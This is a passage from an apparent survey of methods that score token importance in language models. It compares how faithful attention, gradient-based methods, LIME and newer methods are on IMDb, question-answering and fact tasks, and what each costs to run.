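Removing whole tokens leaves unnatural text, and the result depends only on their order. An alternative by Zhao and Shan treats each score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token. It draws random versions of the text and measures the distance between the model's output probabilities on each version and on the full text. If d₀ is that distance for a blank text, the measures are

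soft sufficiency = (d₀ − distance when keeping high-scoring tokens) / d₀

soft comprehensiveness = (distance when removing high-scoring tokens) / d₀,

with any negative sufficiency set to zero. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan found that methods with higher average scores have an unfair advantage because they keep more of the text. On IMDb reviews with the smaller Llama, random scores beat both gradients and attention, with a soft sufficiency of 0.132 compared with 0.087 for gradients and 0.052 for attention. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while gradients kept 21 and attention kept 17.

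Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same share π of the tokens on average:

(s₁^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π.

Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for instance, would keep 1.5 of three words on average. Keeping an average of one word requires an α of about 2.27, which changes the probabilities to 0.79, 0.21 and 0.01 but preserves their order. Huang and Chan vary π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

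With this correction, the methods beat random scores only when π was above about one half, and even then not always. For both smaller models on Treebank sentences, random scores had better soft comprehensiveness than attention and all three gradient methods in the table. On IMDb with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, soft comprehensiveness was 0.211 for attention, 0.182 for random scores and 0.165 for plain gradients. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the models simply need more context. Redundancy is another possible reason for the results on the measure based on removing words, since removing a few words leaves others with the same evidence.

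Huang and Chan also repeated the test with the attention weights frozen at their values for the full text, so that removing a token did not shift its weight to the remaining ones. In the two smaller models, plain gradients led attention in soft sufficiency by 0.006 to 0.007 without freezing and by 0.006 to 0.011 with it, averaged over five datasets. The shift in weights therefore made little difference to this comparison.

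#### Evidence spread over many words

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama on IMDb, using 1,000 short reviews of 200 to 500 characters. They replaced token embeddings with zeros and measured the probability of the correct answer. Their summary score is the average when only the top tokens remain minus the average when only the top tokens are missing, so higher is better:

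| Score | IMDb reviews | Questions about a passage | Simple facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| Attention, last layer | 11.9 | 60.1 | 19.6 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | −3.3 | 10.8 |
| Gradient × input | 1.7 | 29.2 | 8.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.1 | 61.6 | 14.6 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 30.2 | 74.8 | 28.1 |

The last row is their own method, which starts from the output token and works backwards through a simplified, linear version of the network.

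The answer to a question about a passage usually depends on one short span, whereas the sentiment of a review is spread over many tokens. Attention and integrated gradients scored about 60 on the questions but only 11 or 12 on the reviews. Blanking tokens in random order also did less damage to the reviews, where the average probability was 84 on the paper's scale, compared with 51 for the questions. Redundancy leaves less room for good and bad methods to differ, but it can't fully explain the low review scores, because Layer-wise Target Propagation still reached 30.2. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this to how their method adds up evidence from many tokens.

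### Running costs

Huang and Chan measured how long each method took to score one IMDb review with the smaller Llama. Attention took 0.31 seconds, plain gradients and gradient × input took 0.63, and integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.45. Value Zeroing, which is similar to leave-one-out but blanks a token's value vectors inside the network, took 45.2 seconds. Attention was therefore only about a third of a second faster per review than plain gradients or gradient × input.

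They did not time LIME. By default, it runs the model on 5,000 altered texts for each review. If each run took as long as computing the attention scores, which also takes one run, LIME would take about 26 minutes per review. Processing many altered texts at once would shorten that.

Atanasova and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations each method needed to explain BERT's predictions. LIME needed about 750 times as many as a gradient on film reviews and 570 times as many on tweets, but only four times as many on sentence pairs. The tweets and sentence pairs are similar in length, so the difference between them probably comes from LIME's settings. Sampled Shapley values needed about 4,500 times as many operations as a gradient on the film reviews.

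### Which rankings hold across tests

The ranking by speed is the most dependable. Attention and plain gradients are fast, integrated gradients take several times longer, and LIME is usually much slower still.

For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient did well at matching human marks, at masking words in short texts and at finding planted shortcuts. These tests are quite different, so their agreement is some evidence for the method. But for Llama, plain gradients did no better than random at identifying which words to remove from film reviews. Huang and Chan found this, as did Jantsch and colleagues using a different measure.

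They both also found that last-layer attention beats plain gradients on film reviews, but they disagree on questions about a passage. Gradients beat attention in the deletion tests on BoolQ, while attention was far ahead on the questions Jantsch and colleagues used. So the task alone doesn't determine which method is better.

Comparisons of integrated gradients with plain gradients are just as mixed. Integrated gradients did worse at finding ratings in film reviews with BERT, better in all three tests by Jantsch and colleagues, and about the same at removing words from reviews in Huang and Chan's tests.

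LIME helped people guess a model's predictions better than any other method, but did worse than gradient norms when Atanasova and colleagues masked words. Neither of the 2026 comparisons includes LIME, so they cannot be used to rank it against attention or gradients on large language models.

The new methods in the 2026 papers also need independent tests. Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average soft comprehensiveness in all three models. But for each model and dataset, they chose the number of layers it combines by its results on the same measures. The standard methods had no such tuning, so some of Grad-ELLM's lead may come from this tuning.
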